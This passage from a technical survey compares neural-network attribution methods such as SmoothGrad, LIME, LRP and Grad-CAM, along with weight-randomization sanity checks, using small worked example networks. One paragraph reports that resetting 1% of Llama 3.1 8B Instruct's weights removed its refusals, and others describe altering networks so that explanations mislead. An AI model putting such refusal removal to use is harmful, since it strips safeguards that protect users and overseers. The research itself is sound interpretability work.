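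T[f](x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

At (3, 1) this gives (0.92, 0.08). The expected version is a function-only, linear operator, and it handles ties better than the gradient. At (2, 2), half the copies fall on each side of the bend, so networks A and B both get (0.5, 0.5), whereas backpropagation returns (0, 1) for one and (1, 0) for the other.

The user still has to choose σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the usual choice is 10 to 20% of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values. Under this rule the operator uses x directly to set the noise level, so a uniform image gets no noise. Noise can also push pixels out of the valid range, for example beyond pure white. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, therefore advises keeping the noisy copies within that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the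 noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to copies outside the range, and its measure of this effect reached 12.6% in a simple experiment. The valid range is a property of the data, but the user can fix it in advance.

The same smoothing can be applied to other gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, so SmoothGrad is a procedure that turns one operator into another. *SmoothGrad* also reports that adding noise to the training images, which changes W but not the operator, made the maps sharper.

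Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply the weights by random factors instead of adding noise to the input, and average the explanations of the resulting networks. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes FusionGrad as a mix of NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad. The operator may use W, so it can compute NoiseGrad's perturbed networks, even though they represent functions other than f_W. For instance, if the output weight of the first hidden unit in network A becomes 1.1, the gradient at (3, 1) changes from (1, 0) to (1.1, −0.1).

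The expected NoiseGrad map is a weight-dependent operator, even though the gradient is function-only. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x − 1) and a deeper one that computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) represent the same function, but the deeper network multiplies x by two noisy weights instead of one. The noise therefore moves the bend further, which changes the average slope near x = 1. The spread of the noisy maps also has no Bayesian meaning because, as Bykov and colleagues point out, the noise does not come from a posterior.

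LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) draws random variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this model are the relevance scores. Suppose that the variations of (3, 1) come from switching features off, meaning that they become 0. Network A's outputs are then 3 for (3, 1), 3 for (3, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). A linear model with a constant and two coefficients fits any three of these outputs exactly, but the coefficients depend on which three LIME happens to draw:

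| Variations drawn | Relevance |
|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| all four, equally weighted | (2.5, 0.5) |

The last row equals the Shapley values. With many features, LIME can try only a small fraction of their combinations. Chen and colleagues used segments 16 time steps wide as the features, and 128 variations for each voltage signal.

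The smallest change that admits random methods is a further subscript for the random state, T_{x,W,ξ}, like the ξ that Chen and colleagues add to their shorthand. A fixed random seed also turns LIME into a deterministic rule, but this only hides the sampling error. For a Bayesian network the error matters, because Bykov and colleagues attribute all variation among the maps to the weights. Chen and colleagues split the variance of each score into two parts:

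Var(R) = Var_W(E_ξ[R]) + E_W[Var_ξ(R)].

The first term is the variation between networks after averaging over LIME's randomness, and the second is the average variation between LIME runs on the same network. Their experiments pair each sampled network with a single LIME run, so they measure only the sum of the two terms. Separating them would take several runs per network.

### Background examples and training statistics

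KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit similar to LIME's. A network cannot run with features missing, so KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from a set of background examples and averages the outputs. With (0, 0) as the only background example, the relevance for network A at (3, 1) is (2.5, 0.5), as before. With (0, 2) it is (1.5, −0.5), and with both examples it is the average, (2, 0). The background examples are not determined by f, x or W, but the user can choose them once and keep them, so they amount to a baseline with several members. For large inputs, KernelSHAP also samples the feature combinations at random, so it again needs a random state.

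PatternAttribution, by Kindermans and co-authors, depends on the data in a less obvious way. It starts from the observation that some of a unit's weights serve to cancel disturbances in its inputs, not to detect anything. The method therefore estimates from the training data how each input of a unit varies with the unit's output. For a linear unit with output y = w · x, this pattern is

a = cov(x, y) / var(y),

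and the backward pass multiplies by w_i·a_i instead of the weight w_i.

Suppose a network computes x1 − x2, and in the training data x1 is a signal plus an unrelated disturbance, while x2 is the disturbance alone. The output is then the signal. The pattern is (1, 0), its elementwise product with the weights (1, −1) is (1, 0), and at the input (3, 1) the whole output of 2 is attributed to x1. Suppose that in another dataset x1 is the disturbance and x2 is the disturbance minus the signal. The output is again the signal, but the pattern is (0, −1), the product is (0, 1), and at the same input the whole output is attributed to x2. The function, the weights and the input are the same in both cases, so no operator T_{x,W} can produce both explanations.

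Writing the dataset as a third subscript, T_{x,W,D}, solves this. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets a precedent by defining an attribution method as a map from a network and a dataset to a list of scores. The patterns also depend on the weights, so even with D fixed, a hundred networks sampled from a posterior require a hundred sets of patterns.

### Scores for hidden layers and hidden units

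Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) scores the positions in a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Let A_{k,p} be the value of channel k at position p, and α_k the slope of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over all positions. The relevance of a position is

R_p = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_{k,p}).

In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so Grad-CAM produces 196 scores. Once software enlarges this map to the size of the image, Grad-CAM assigns a score to every pixel and fits the definition as a weight-dependent operator, with the layer fixed in advance. The fit is somewhat artificial, since each score stands for a block of 256 pixels, and a unit in a late layer responds to a much larger area than the block beneath it. The enlargement also requires hidden units that correspond to places in the image.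 The three hidden units in network A don't, so their scores can't be enlarged into scores for x1 and x2.

Research on language models often studies the hidden units themselves. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to find the components that cause a model to give a certain answer. One simple method multiplies the difference in a unit's value between two inputs by the slope of the output with respect to that unit. For network A with the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), the hidden values are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The slopes are 1, 1 and −1, so the scores are (2, −2, 0). The scores add up to zero because the output is 3 for both inputs, but they show that two units changed in opposite directions.

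Arora and colleagues' method learns its scores. Each training step draws an original input, a second input and a number k. Roughly the k highest-scoring components keep their values for the original input, while the others move towards their values for the second. The method then adjusts the scores to keep the output close to the original answer. It scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

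The components can also be weights. Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes responsible for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Resetting 1% of its weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities. This application is not a local explanation, because it needs a second setting of the weights, a dataset and a training objective, and its result describes a behaviour across many inputs.

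The definition can cover scores for hidden units if the relevance function's type is changed from ℝ^d → ℝ^d to ℝ^d → ℝ^m, where m is the number of components, but the Bayesian framework may not work with these scores. For the same two inputs, the scores of network B are (−2, 2, 0). If a posterior sample contained networks A and B, the average would be (0, 0, 0), as if no hidden unit had mattered. The first unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) in network A and ReLU(x2 − x1) in network B, so averaging its scores makes no sense. Unlike input features, hidden units generally do not keep their meaning from one network to the next. The problem should be smaller when all sampled weights lie close to a single trained setting.

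Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), one of the LRP variants that Xiong and colleagues analyse, computes the relevance that reaches each input feature through a chosen hidden unit. With LRP-0, network A's relevance at (3, 1) is (3, −1) through the first unit and (0, 1) through the second. Each result is a list of d scores, so CRP fits the definition once the user has picked a unit.

### Scores for pairs

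Interaction scores describe how much two features matter in combination. A common formula compares removing them separately with removing them together:

I_12 = f(x) − f(x without x1) − f(x without x2) + f(x without both).

For network A at (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the interaction is 3 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −1. It is negative because each input can partly replace the other, which is also why the occlusion scores add up to less than the full change in output.

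Another approach uses second derivatives, which measure how the slope with respect to one feature changes with the value of another. A ReLU network has constant slopes within each linear piece, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere and do not show the interaction in network A. *Explaining Explanations* avoids this problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function.

With either formula, the relevance function has to return a table, so it maps ℝ^d to ℝ^{d×d}. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the table has about 22.7 billion entries, so users have to group the pixels or select pairs.

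Xiong and colleagues use the removal formula to test their joint relevance of hidden units. For pairs of channels in different layers of VGG-16, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured interactions. The fall in the output when both channels were removed had a correlation of only 0.04, and the sum of the channels' individual LRP scores was useless for predicting the interactions. For larger clusters of units, joint relevance had only a small advantage, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.34 and 0.33 for the other two methods.

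Joint relevance does not divide the output among all units of a network. Adding a unit from another layer usually makes the joint relevance smaller, just as adding a condition makes an event less probable. Xiong and colleagues therefore sketch an additive alternative that splits the relevance of each path equally among its units. Both versions need a relevance function that scores every set of units, not just single units.

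### Relevance as the solution of an optimization problem

A counterfactual example is an input that resembles the original but leads to a different output. For a rejected loan application, it could be the same application with a slightly higher income, which the network would have accepted. For network A at (3, 1), the nearest input with an output of 2 is (2, 1). This is a list of d numbers, so it has the right type, but the numbers are feature values, not scores. Subtracting the original input turns them into something like scores, (−1, 0). A more serious difficulty is that the nearest example may not be unique. At (2, 2), moving to either (3, 2) or (2, 3) raises the output from 2 to 3, and the two are equally close.

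The same problem can arise for methods that define relevance itself by minimization. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls a set of features relevant if the output stays nearly constant when the other features take random values. The best explanation is the smallest such set. Finding it is extremely hard in the worst case, and so is getting close to the smallest size by any non-trivial factor. The practical version therefore gives each feature a score s_i between 0 and 1 and replaces the input by the mixture

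y = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ n,

where n is a random input from a reference distribution. It looks for the scores that minimize

E[(f(x) − f(y))²] + λ · Σ_i s_i.

The first term penalizes changes in the output and the second penalizes high scores, with λ setting the balance.

For network A at (2, 2), with λ = 0.8 and a reference distribution that always returns zeros, keeping either input is enough to preserve the output. Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) therefore reach the minimum of 0.76. Their average, (0.45, 0.45), has a value of 1.93, which makes it a poor explanation by the method's standard. Averaging such maps over a posterior can therefore produce a map that is not a good explanation for any sampled network.

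These scores are defined using only f, x and the reference distribution, but the procedure for finding them also depends on the weights. The paper uses gradient descent from a map with equal scores. In the example, the two inputs are tied at this starting point, and backpropagation breaks the tie differently in the two networks, so the search ends at (0, 0.9) for network A and at (0.9, 0) for network B. The paper also approximates the expected value layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed, and this approximation depends on how the network computes its function. The method still achieved its aim on handwritten digits, where restoring the highest-scoring pixels of a randomized image brought the output back to its original value faster than with any competing method.

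The definition can cover methods that find scores by minimization if the operator either returns a set of score lists or follows a specified rule for choosing one, including the starting point and the solver. Matryoshka Attribution also needs such a rule, because adding the same number to all its scores changes neither their order nor the objective, so there are always infinitely many solutions.

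### The methods compared

All these changes fit into one formula, R(x) = T_{x,W,D,ξ}[f_W](x) with m scores instead of d, plus a rule for choosing among several solutions. The claim by Bykov and colleagues holds for methods that return one score per input feature if the user fixes the data, the random state and the solver. Their averages and percentiles also work for other lists of scores, but only if each position in the list means the same thing in every sampled network.

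In the table, a method uses x directly if its formula includes the input, or hidden values computed from it, other than through f. A dash marks methods that depend on the network's weights, on which linearity places almost no restriction. The entries do not account for ties.

| Method | Fits as written | Depends on W beyond f | Uses x directly | Linear in f | Needs anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
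| Gradient | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Absolute gradient | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Gradient times input | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients and other methods with a fixed path | yes | no | yes | yes | baseline, path |
| Integrated Gradients with Informed Baseline Search | with fixed samples | no | yes | no | points on the decision boundary |
| Expected Gradients | with fixed data | no | yes | yes | set of baselines |
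| Occlusion | yes | no | yes | yes | baseline |
| Shapley values, computed exactly | yes | no | yes | yes | baseline |
| Total size of connection weights | yes | yes | no | – | no |
| LRP-0 with biases, ReLU network | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Other LRP rules, including composites | yes | yes | yes | – | rule and settings for each layer |
| Optimal transport with Sinkhorn's method | yes | yes | yes | – | reference flow |
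| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | – | baseline |
| SmoothGrad | in expectation | no | only to set σ | yes | noise level, random draws |
| NoiseGrad, FusionGrad | in expectation | yes | depends on the method averaged | – | noise level, random draws |
| LIME | with fixed draws | no | yes | no, if the fit is sparse | random variations |
| KernelSHAP | with fixed data and draws | no | yes | yes | background examples, random draws |
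| PatternAttribution | with fixed data | yes | yes | – | training statistics |
| Grad-CAM | after enlargement | yes | yes | – | choice of layer |
| Concept Relevance Propagation | for a chosen unit | yes | yes | – | hidden unit, LRP rule |
| Slope-based scores for hidden units | no | yes | yes | – | second input |
| Matryoshka Attribution | no | yes | scores a dataset, not one x | – | input pairs, objective, random draws |
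| Interaction scores by removal | no | no | yes | yes | baseline |
| Joint relevance of hidden units | no | yes | yes | – | LRP rule |
| Counterfactual examples | in type only | no | yes | no | distance, target output, choice among solutions |
| Rate-distortion approach | with a fixed solver | only through the solver | yes | no | reference distribution, λ, choice among solutions |

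## Should two networks that compute the same function get the same relevance?

Methods that depend on the weights can treat networks A and B differently, although both return the larger of two inputs. Network B swaps the roles that x1 and x2 have in network A. At (3, 1), the only unit that is on in B is ReLU(x1), so the whole output of 3 comes through a unit with no connection to x2.

LRP-gamma, the propagation rule that favours positive weights, therefore gives network B the relevance (3, 0). For network A it gives (2.4, 0.6). Methods based on the gradient do not distinguish the two networks:

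| Method, at the input (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (2.4, 0.6) | (3, 0) |
| Positive weights | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

At (1, 3) the networks change places. LRP-gamma gives (0, 3) for network A and (0.6, 2.4) for network B.

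Reordering the hidden units does not change LRP-gamma's scores, and neither does doubling a unit's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones. Networks A and B still get different scores under LRP-gamma because x2 has two opposite effects in network A, which cancel under LRP-0 but not under LRP-gamma.

### Defect or description

One view is that the difference is a defect, because the networks give the same output for every input, yet x2 has a positive score in one and none in the other. Nielsen and colleagues therefore list implementation invariance among the requirements for an attribution method.

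A small change to network B makes the objection sharper. Add two copies of the unit ReLU(x2), one with output weight t and one with output weight −t. They cancel for every input, so the network still returns the larger number. But LRP-gamma with γ = 1 counts the positive weight twice, and at (3, 1) the relevance becomes

(18/(6 + t), 3t/(6 + t)).

The relevance vector is (3, 0) for t = 0, (1.5, 1.5) for t = 6, and (1, 2) for t = 12. Someone could therefore make x2 look more important than x1 without changing any prediction.

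On the other reading, the scores differ because the computations differ. Changing x2 at only one of the places where it enters the network shows this difference. In network A at (3, 1), setting x2 to 0 inside the unit ReLU(x2) lowers the output from 3 to 2, while setting it to 0 inside ReLU(x1 − x2) raises the output to 4. In network B, x2 enters only a unit that is off and remains off, so the output stays at 3. Engineers who want to prune or repair network A need to know that x2 takes part in the computation, which they cannot learn from the function max(x1, x2).

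This supports giving the two networks different explanations, but it does not support the score of 0.6, which comes from the choice of γ. A faithful description of network A would list the two effects of x2, 1 and −1, separately, as relevance over paths does. A single score per feature has to combine them, and the computation does not determine how.

The choice between the readings therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for. A patient who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis has no use for a difference between networks A and B, but it may be the main thing a developer looking for redundant units wants to know.

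### Which output function?

Researchers who want relevance to depend on the function alone must still say which function they mean, a logit or a softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that many different logits give the same probabilities. If one adds the same function g(x) to every logit, the softmax becomes

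e^(f_i(x) + g(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x) + g(x)) = e^(f_i(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x)),

because the factor e^(g(x)) cancels. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), which can be anything.

Suppose network A outputs the logit for class 1, and class 2 has a constant logit of 1. At (3, 1) the logits are 3 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5·x2 to both logits changes them to 8 and 6 but leaves the probabilities the same. The gradient of the first logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), and gradient times input changes from (3, 0) to (3, 5). x2 now ranks first, although it still has no influence on the probabilities near this input.

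Implementation invariance allows this if f is the logit, because the two networks' logits are different functions. If f is the probability, the networks compute the same function, and the gradient of the logit becomes a weight-dependent operator. Whether an operator is "function-only" therefore depends on which output is chosen as f. Critics who object to LRP-gamma because it assigns different relevance to networks A and B should, for consistency, also object to most explanations of logits.

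One solution is to explain the probability, whose gradient is about (0.105, 0) for both versions of the example. But this gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. With logits of 12 and 1, the slope of the probability is about 0.00002 times the slope of the logit difference. Another solution is to explain the logit difference, which is unaffected by g, remains piecewise linear, and has the gradient (1, 0) in both versions. With more than two classes, one can subtract the average of all logits from the one being explained.

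The 2023 paper *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* also considers the logarithm of the probability. In preliminary tests with Grad-CAM and a variant of it, the maps for the log-probability were, with few exceptions, hard to distinguish from those for the plain probability.

It is easy to change a network's logits without changing its softmax probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a version of the image classifier VGG19 altered in this way. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The paper argues that many of the same considerations extend to LRP and DeepLIFT. The alteration was deliberate, so it does not show that ordinary training produces networks like this.

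Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible even though the loss does not constrain g. They hypothesize that a logit also acts as an unnormalized log-density, so the network implicitly models what images of a class look like. The gradient then makes sense to the extent that this implicit model matches the real distribution of images. They tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Adding a training objective that brought the implicit model closer to the data improved the gradient maps, but accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Making the match worse made the maps worse. If the hypothesis is right, a logit gradient partly shows what the network associates with a class, as well as what separates that class from the others.

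They therefore recommend that pixel-removal tests record the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit. Researchers have not settled on one output. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Results for simple gradient methods fluctuated between the two.

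### Tests that randomize the weights

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the function changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the map at each stage with the original. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others with their trained weights. A map that hardly changes when the network has lost what it learned cannot help anyone find errors in the network.

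They ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlations, with and without the signs of the scores, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed.

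Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU on the way back. In network A at (1, −2), the unit ReLU(−x2) is on and has an output weight of −1. In the ordinary gradient, this negative value cancels the effect of x2 in the first unit, and the result is (1, 0). Guided backpropagation sets it to zero and gives (1, −1). For network B, guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), so the method is also weight-dependent.

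Kindermans and colleagues remark that guided backpropagation and the gradient can both differ between networks that have different weights but always make the same predictions. This is true of guided backpropagation but not of the gradient, because equal functions have equal gradients wherever the gradients exist.

The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores with the original maps stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the similarity to multiplying by the input. This multiplication preserves the shape of a digit on a background of zeros even if the gradients are pure noise.

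The architecture can also affect the relevance map. In a network with one small convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. That pattern is the same throughout uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map resembles the output of an edge detector even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of edge detectors, which use neither a network nor training data, looked much like some published explanations.

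They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training examples. Such a network has learned nothing about the real relation between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and a casual viewer could take the result for a plausible explanation.

### Why positive relevance forgets the later layers

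Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to more methods in *When Explanations Lie* and found that most rules with a modified backward pass fail it, including the positive-weights rule, the common variants of LRP-αβ, and PatternAttribution. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule to pass. LRP-0 also passed, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method.

Their explanation for the positive-weights rule is that it multiplies the relevance in each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix sends every vector to the same line, so the layers near the output can change the overall size or sign of the relevance map but not its pattern.

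Two units per layer are enough to see this. Suppose that in every layer the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. Compare an explanation that starts with all relevance on the first unit with one that starts with all relevance on the second:

| Layers passed | Start at first unit | Start at second unit |
|---|---|---|
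| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so it shrinks exponentially. Negative shares can prevent this. If the units pass on (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the shares still add up to 1, but the difference doubles with every layer. Such rules are also prone to noise, because they amplify small differences along with important ones.

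Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 photographs with the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass with random relevance vectors and recorded how closely these aligned on the way to the input. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for all methods except DeepLIFT and LRP-0, though LRP-αβ with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, it converged like the other methods.

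They also compared explanations of the correct class with those of a random class in the same network. The converging methods produced almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM close to 1, while the other methods scored 0.4 to 0.8. For one photograph, the positive-weights rule produced practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". This agrees with Gibaru and Nyiri, who later measured a correlation of 1.00 between two classes for the same rule.

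Composite rules, which use LRP-0 near the output and another rule in the convolutional layers, only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, randomizing the top layers changes the map, but mainly by brightening some regions and dimming others, and the fine structure stays the same. On ResNet-50, there is still considerable convergence across the whole image.

Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomized, so the original paper overstated the method's failure. In the corrected runs, guided backpropagation was still insensitive to the last layer.

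### Objections to the randomization test

Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, four of the developers of LRP, replied to these results with Weber and others in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2022). They first show that two kinds of test contradict each other. In one, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants identified influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test reversed this order.

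A method can score well on the randomization test by producing noise. The SSIM between the maps from before and after randomization contains a factor that depends on their covariance, and this factor is close to zero if the maps are unrelated. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, so their low similarity after randomization may not come from sensitivity to what the network has learned.

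Their other argument is that randomizing the top layers leaves part of the network intact. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the randomized upper layers. If φ does not depend on a feature, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever g is, so a faithful explanation must give that feature a low score both before and after randomization. In a photograph of a golfer, for example, the grass was already irrelevant to φ, so its score should stay low.

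Large activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another with the same number of activations, and the larger group contributes positively to a randomized unit, the smaller group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

ResNets add another reason, because their skip connections copy values past a layer. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet, the network's 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation also stayed largely the same, as it should if the function has hardly changed.

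These points weaken the test as a way to rank methods, which is all Binder and colleagues claim. They still accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect on the explanation. The points do not fully answer Sixt and colleagues, because comparing two classes does not randomize the network, and noise cannot explain an SSIM near 1. Some similarity between the maps is legitimate, since different classes share the lower layers. But a network that can tell a cat from a dog must use the image differently for the two logits, and nearly identical maps do not show that difference.

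Other re-tests suggest that the task and setup matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so networks trained on different objects should have visibly different maps. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomization.

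Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, finds that the rank correlation is low after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. A low correlation shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a noisy map would also have a low correlation.

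### Networks with a known answer

The tests so far compare explanations with each other or with the effects of damaged images. AttributionLab, by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses networks whose weights are all set by hand, so the researchers know which pixels matter. Designing only the data would not be enough, because a trained network may ignore some of the informative pixels. In one experiment, a trained network perfectly classified images containing two informative objects but had learned to use only the one near the edge. Its accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, when it was shown only the central object.

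The main hand-built network finds the most frequent colour in an image. Its first layers detect particular colours, the next layers count the pixels of each colour, and the counts serve as logits. Every pixel of the winning colour contributes equally to the prediction, every pixel of a competing colour contributes equally against it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues compare each relevance map with this pattern using the F1-score, which combines the share of the relevance that lies on the right pixels with the share of those pixels that the map highlights. A method fails if its score is below 0.5.

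| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | pass with the true background colour as the baseline, fail with black |
| DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT | passes if one ignores the signs, fails if one includes them |
| LIME | passes or fails depending on how software divides the image into segments |
| Grad-CAM | passes for the pixels that support the prediction |

The true background was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 in each colour channel, which looks almost black. But the network contained extra channels that reacted unpredictably to any colour it was not designed for, including black. A small error in the baseline can therefore make a function-only operator fail.

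In another task, the network counted white pixels and returned the remainder after dividing the count by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients performed almost perfectly, while guided backpropagation also marked black pixels as relevant.

AttributionLab also casts doubt on the removal tests that Binder and colleagues rely on. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by three such tests and compared these rankings with the true ones. When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the correlation was 0.02 for inserting pixels, 0.47 for deleting them and 0.65 for Sensitivity-n. Without this response, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with blurred copies, which are more familiar to the network than black pixels, so their results may be less distorted.

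However, AttributionLab cannot show which reading is right for networks A and B. Its ground truth is based on how the output changes when a pixel is added or removed, which depends only on the function. Zhang and colleagues build the counting layers in two ways, with equal and with unequal weights, and use the same ground truth for both, so they assume that the implementation should not matter. Counting is also an easier case, because each pixel contributes the same amount whatever the others do. There is no agreed answer for the maximum of 3 and 1, because x2 is irrelevant while x1 is present but determines the output once x1 is removed.

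### Evidence for each kind of failure

An attribution method can assign different relevance to two networks that compute the same function, or the same relevance to two networks that compute different functions. A method can have either problem without the other.

| Rule | Same function, new weights | New function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same relevance, except at ties | changes if the slopes at the input change |
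| Edge detector | same relevance | never changes |
| Total size of connection weights to the hidden layer | can change | ignores changes in the output weights |
| Positive weights in a deep network | can change | barely responds to the last layers |

Randomizing the weights usually also changes the function, so the test cannot separate the two columns. The rule based on connection weights would pass the test if we randomized the first layer, for the same reason it gives networks A and B different scores.

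Testing whether a method depends on the implementation requires two networks that provably compute the same function. Networks A and B are one such pair. A real network and a copy with its batch normalization merged into the other layers are another. Any difference between the two networks' relevance maps that is not due to rounding error or ties proves that the method is weight-dependent. The test does not need a similarity index or a damaged image.

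Deciding whether the dependence is a defect requires different evidence. If the scores are supposed to describe the computation, changing individual hidden units should have the effects that the scores imply. LRP-gamma only partly meets this standard. At (3, 1), it correctly indicates that x2 is active inside network A and not inside network B, but its score of 0.6 matches none of the measured effects.

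The opposite failure is an explanation that stays the same when the function changes. To demonstrate it, the experimenter must first confirm that the change is relevant to the prediction, because an unchanged explanation can be correct. For example, the functions max(x1, x2) and x1 rightly have the same gradient at (3, 1), because they agree on all nearby inputs. The ResNet experiment shows that even randomizing weights can leave the logits largely unchanged.

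A convincing test keeps the image fixed and changes what the output depends on. For example, one can compute relevance maps for the cat and dog classes on a photograph of both animals, or train one network to recognize the shape in a picture and another to recognize the digit in it. If the two maps are the same, the method has failed. If they differ, one still has to check that each highlights the right object, since random noise would also produce different maps.

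## Should the operator be linear in the output function?

Researchers who average relevance maps over many networks need to know what the average map explains, since it may not be the map of any network in the sample. If the operator is linear in the output function and does not use the weights, the average map explains the average of the networks' output functions.

Bykov and colleagues state this as a lemma. Let T_x be a linear operator that does not depend on W, and let E_W denote the average over the posterior distribution of the weights. Then

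T_x[E_W[f_W]](x) = E_W[T_x[f_W](x)] = E_W[R_W(x)].

The left side of the equation is the explanation map of the averaged function, and the right side is the average of the individual functions' explanation maps. By the paper's theorem, the two are equal almost everywhere for the gradient, for Integrated Gradients, and for LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where LRP-0 equals gradient times input.

### Two equally likely functions

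Suppose the posterior gives probability one half to each of the functions max(x1, x2) and x2 − x1. Wherever x1 is larger than x2, their average is (x1 + x2 − x1)/2 = x2/2. At the input (3, 1), the two outputs are 3 and −2, and the average output is 0.5.

| Operator, at (3, 1) | max(x1, x2) | x2 − x1 | Average of the maps | Map of the average function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
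| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | (−3, 1) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| Absolute gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

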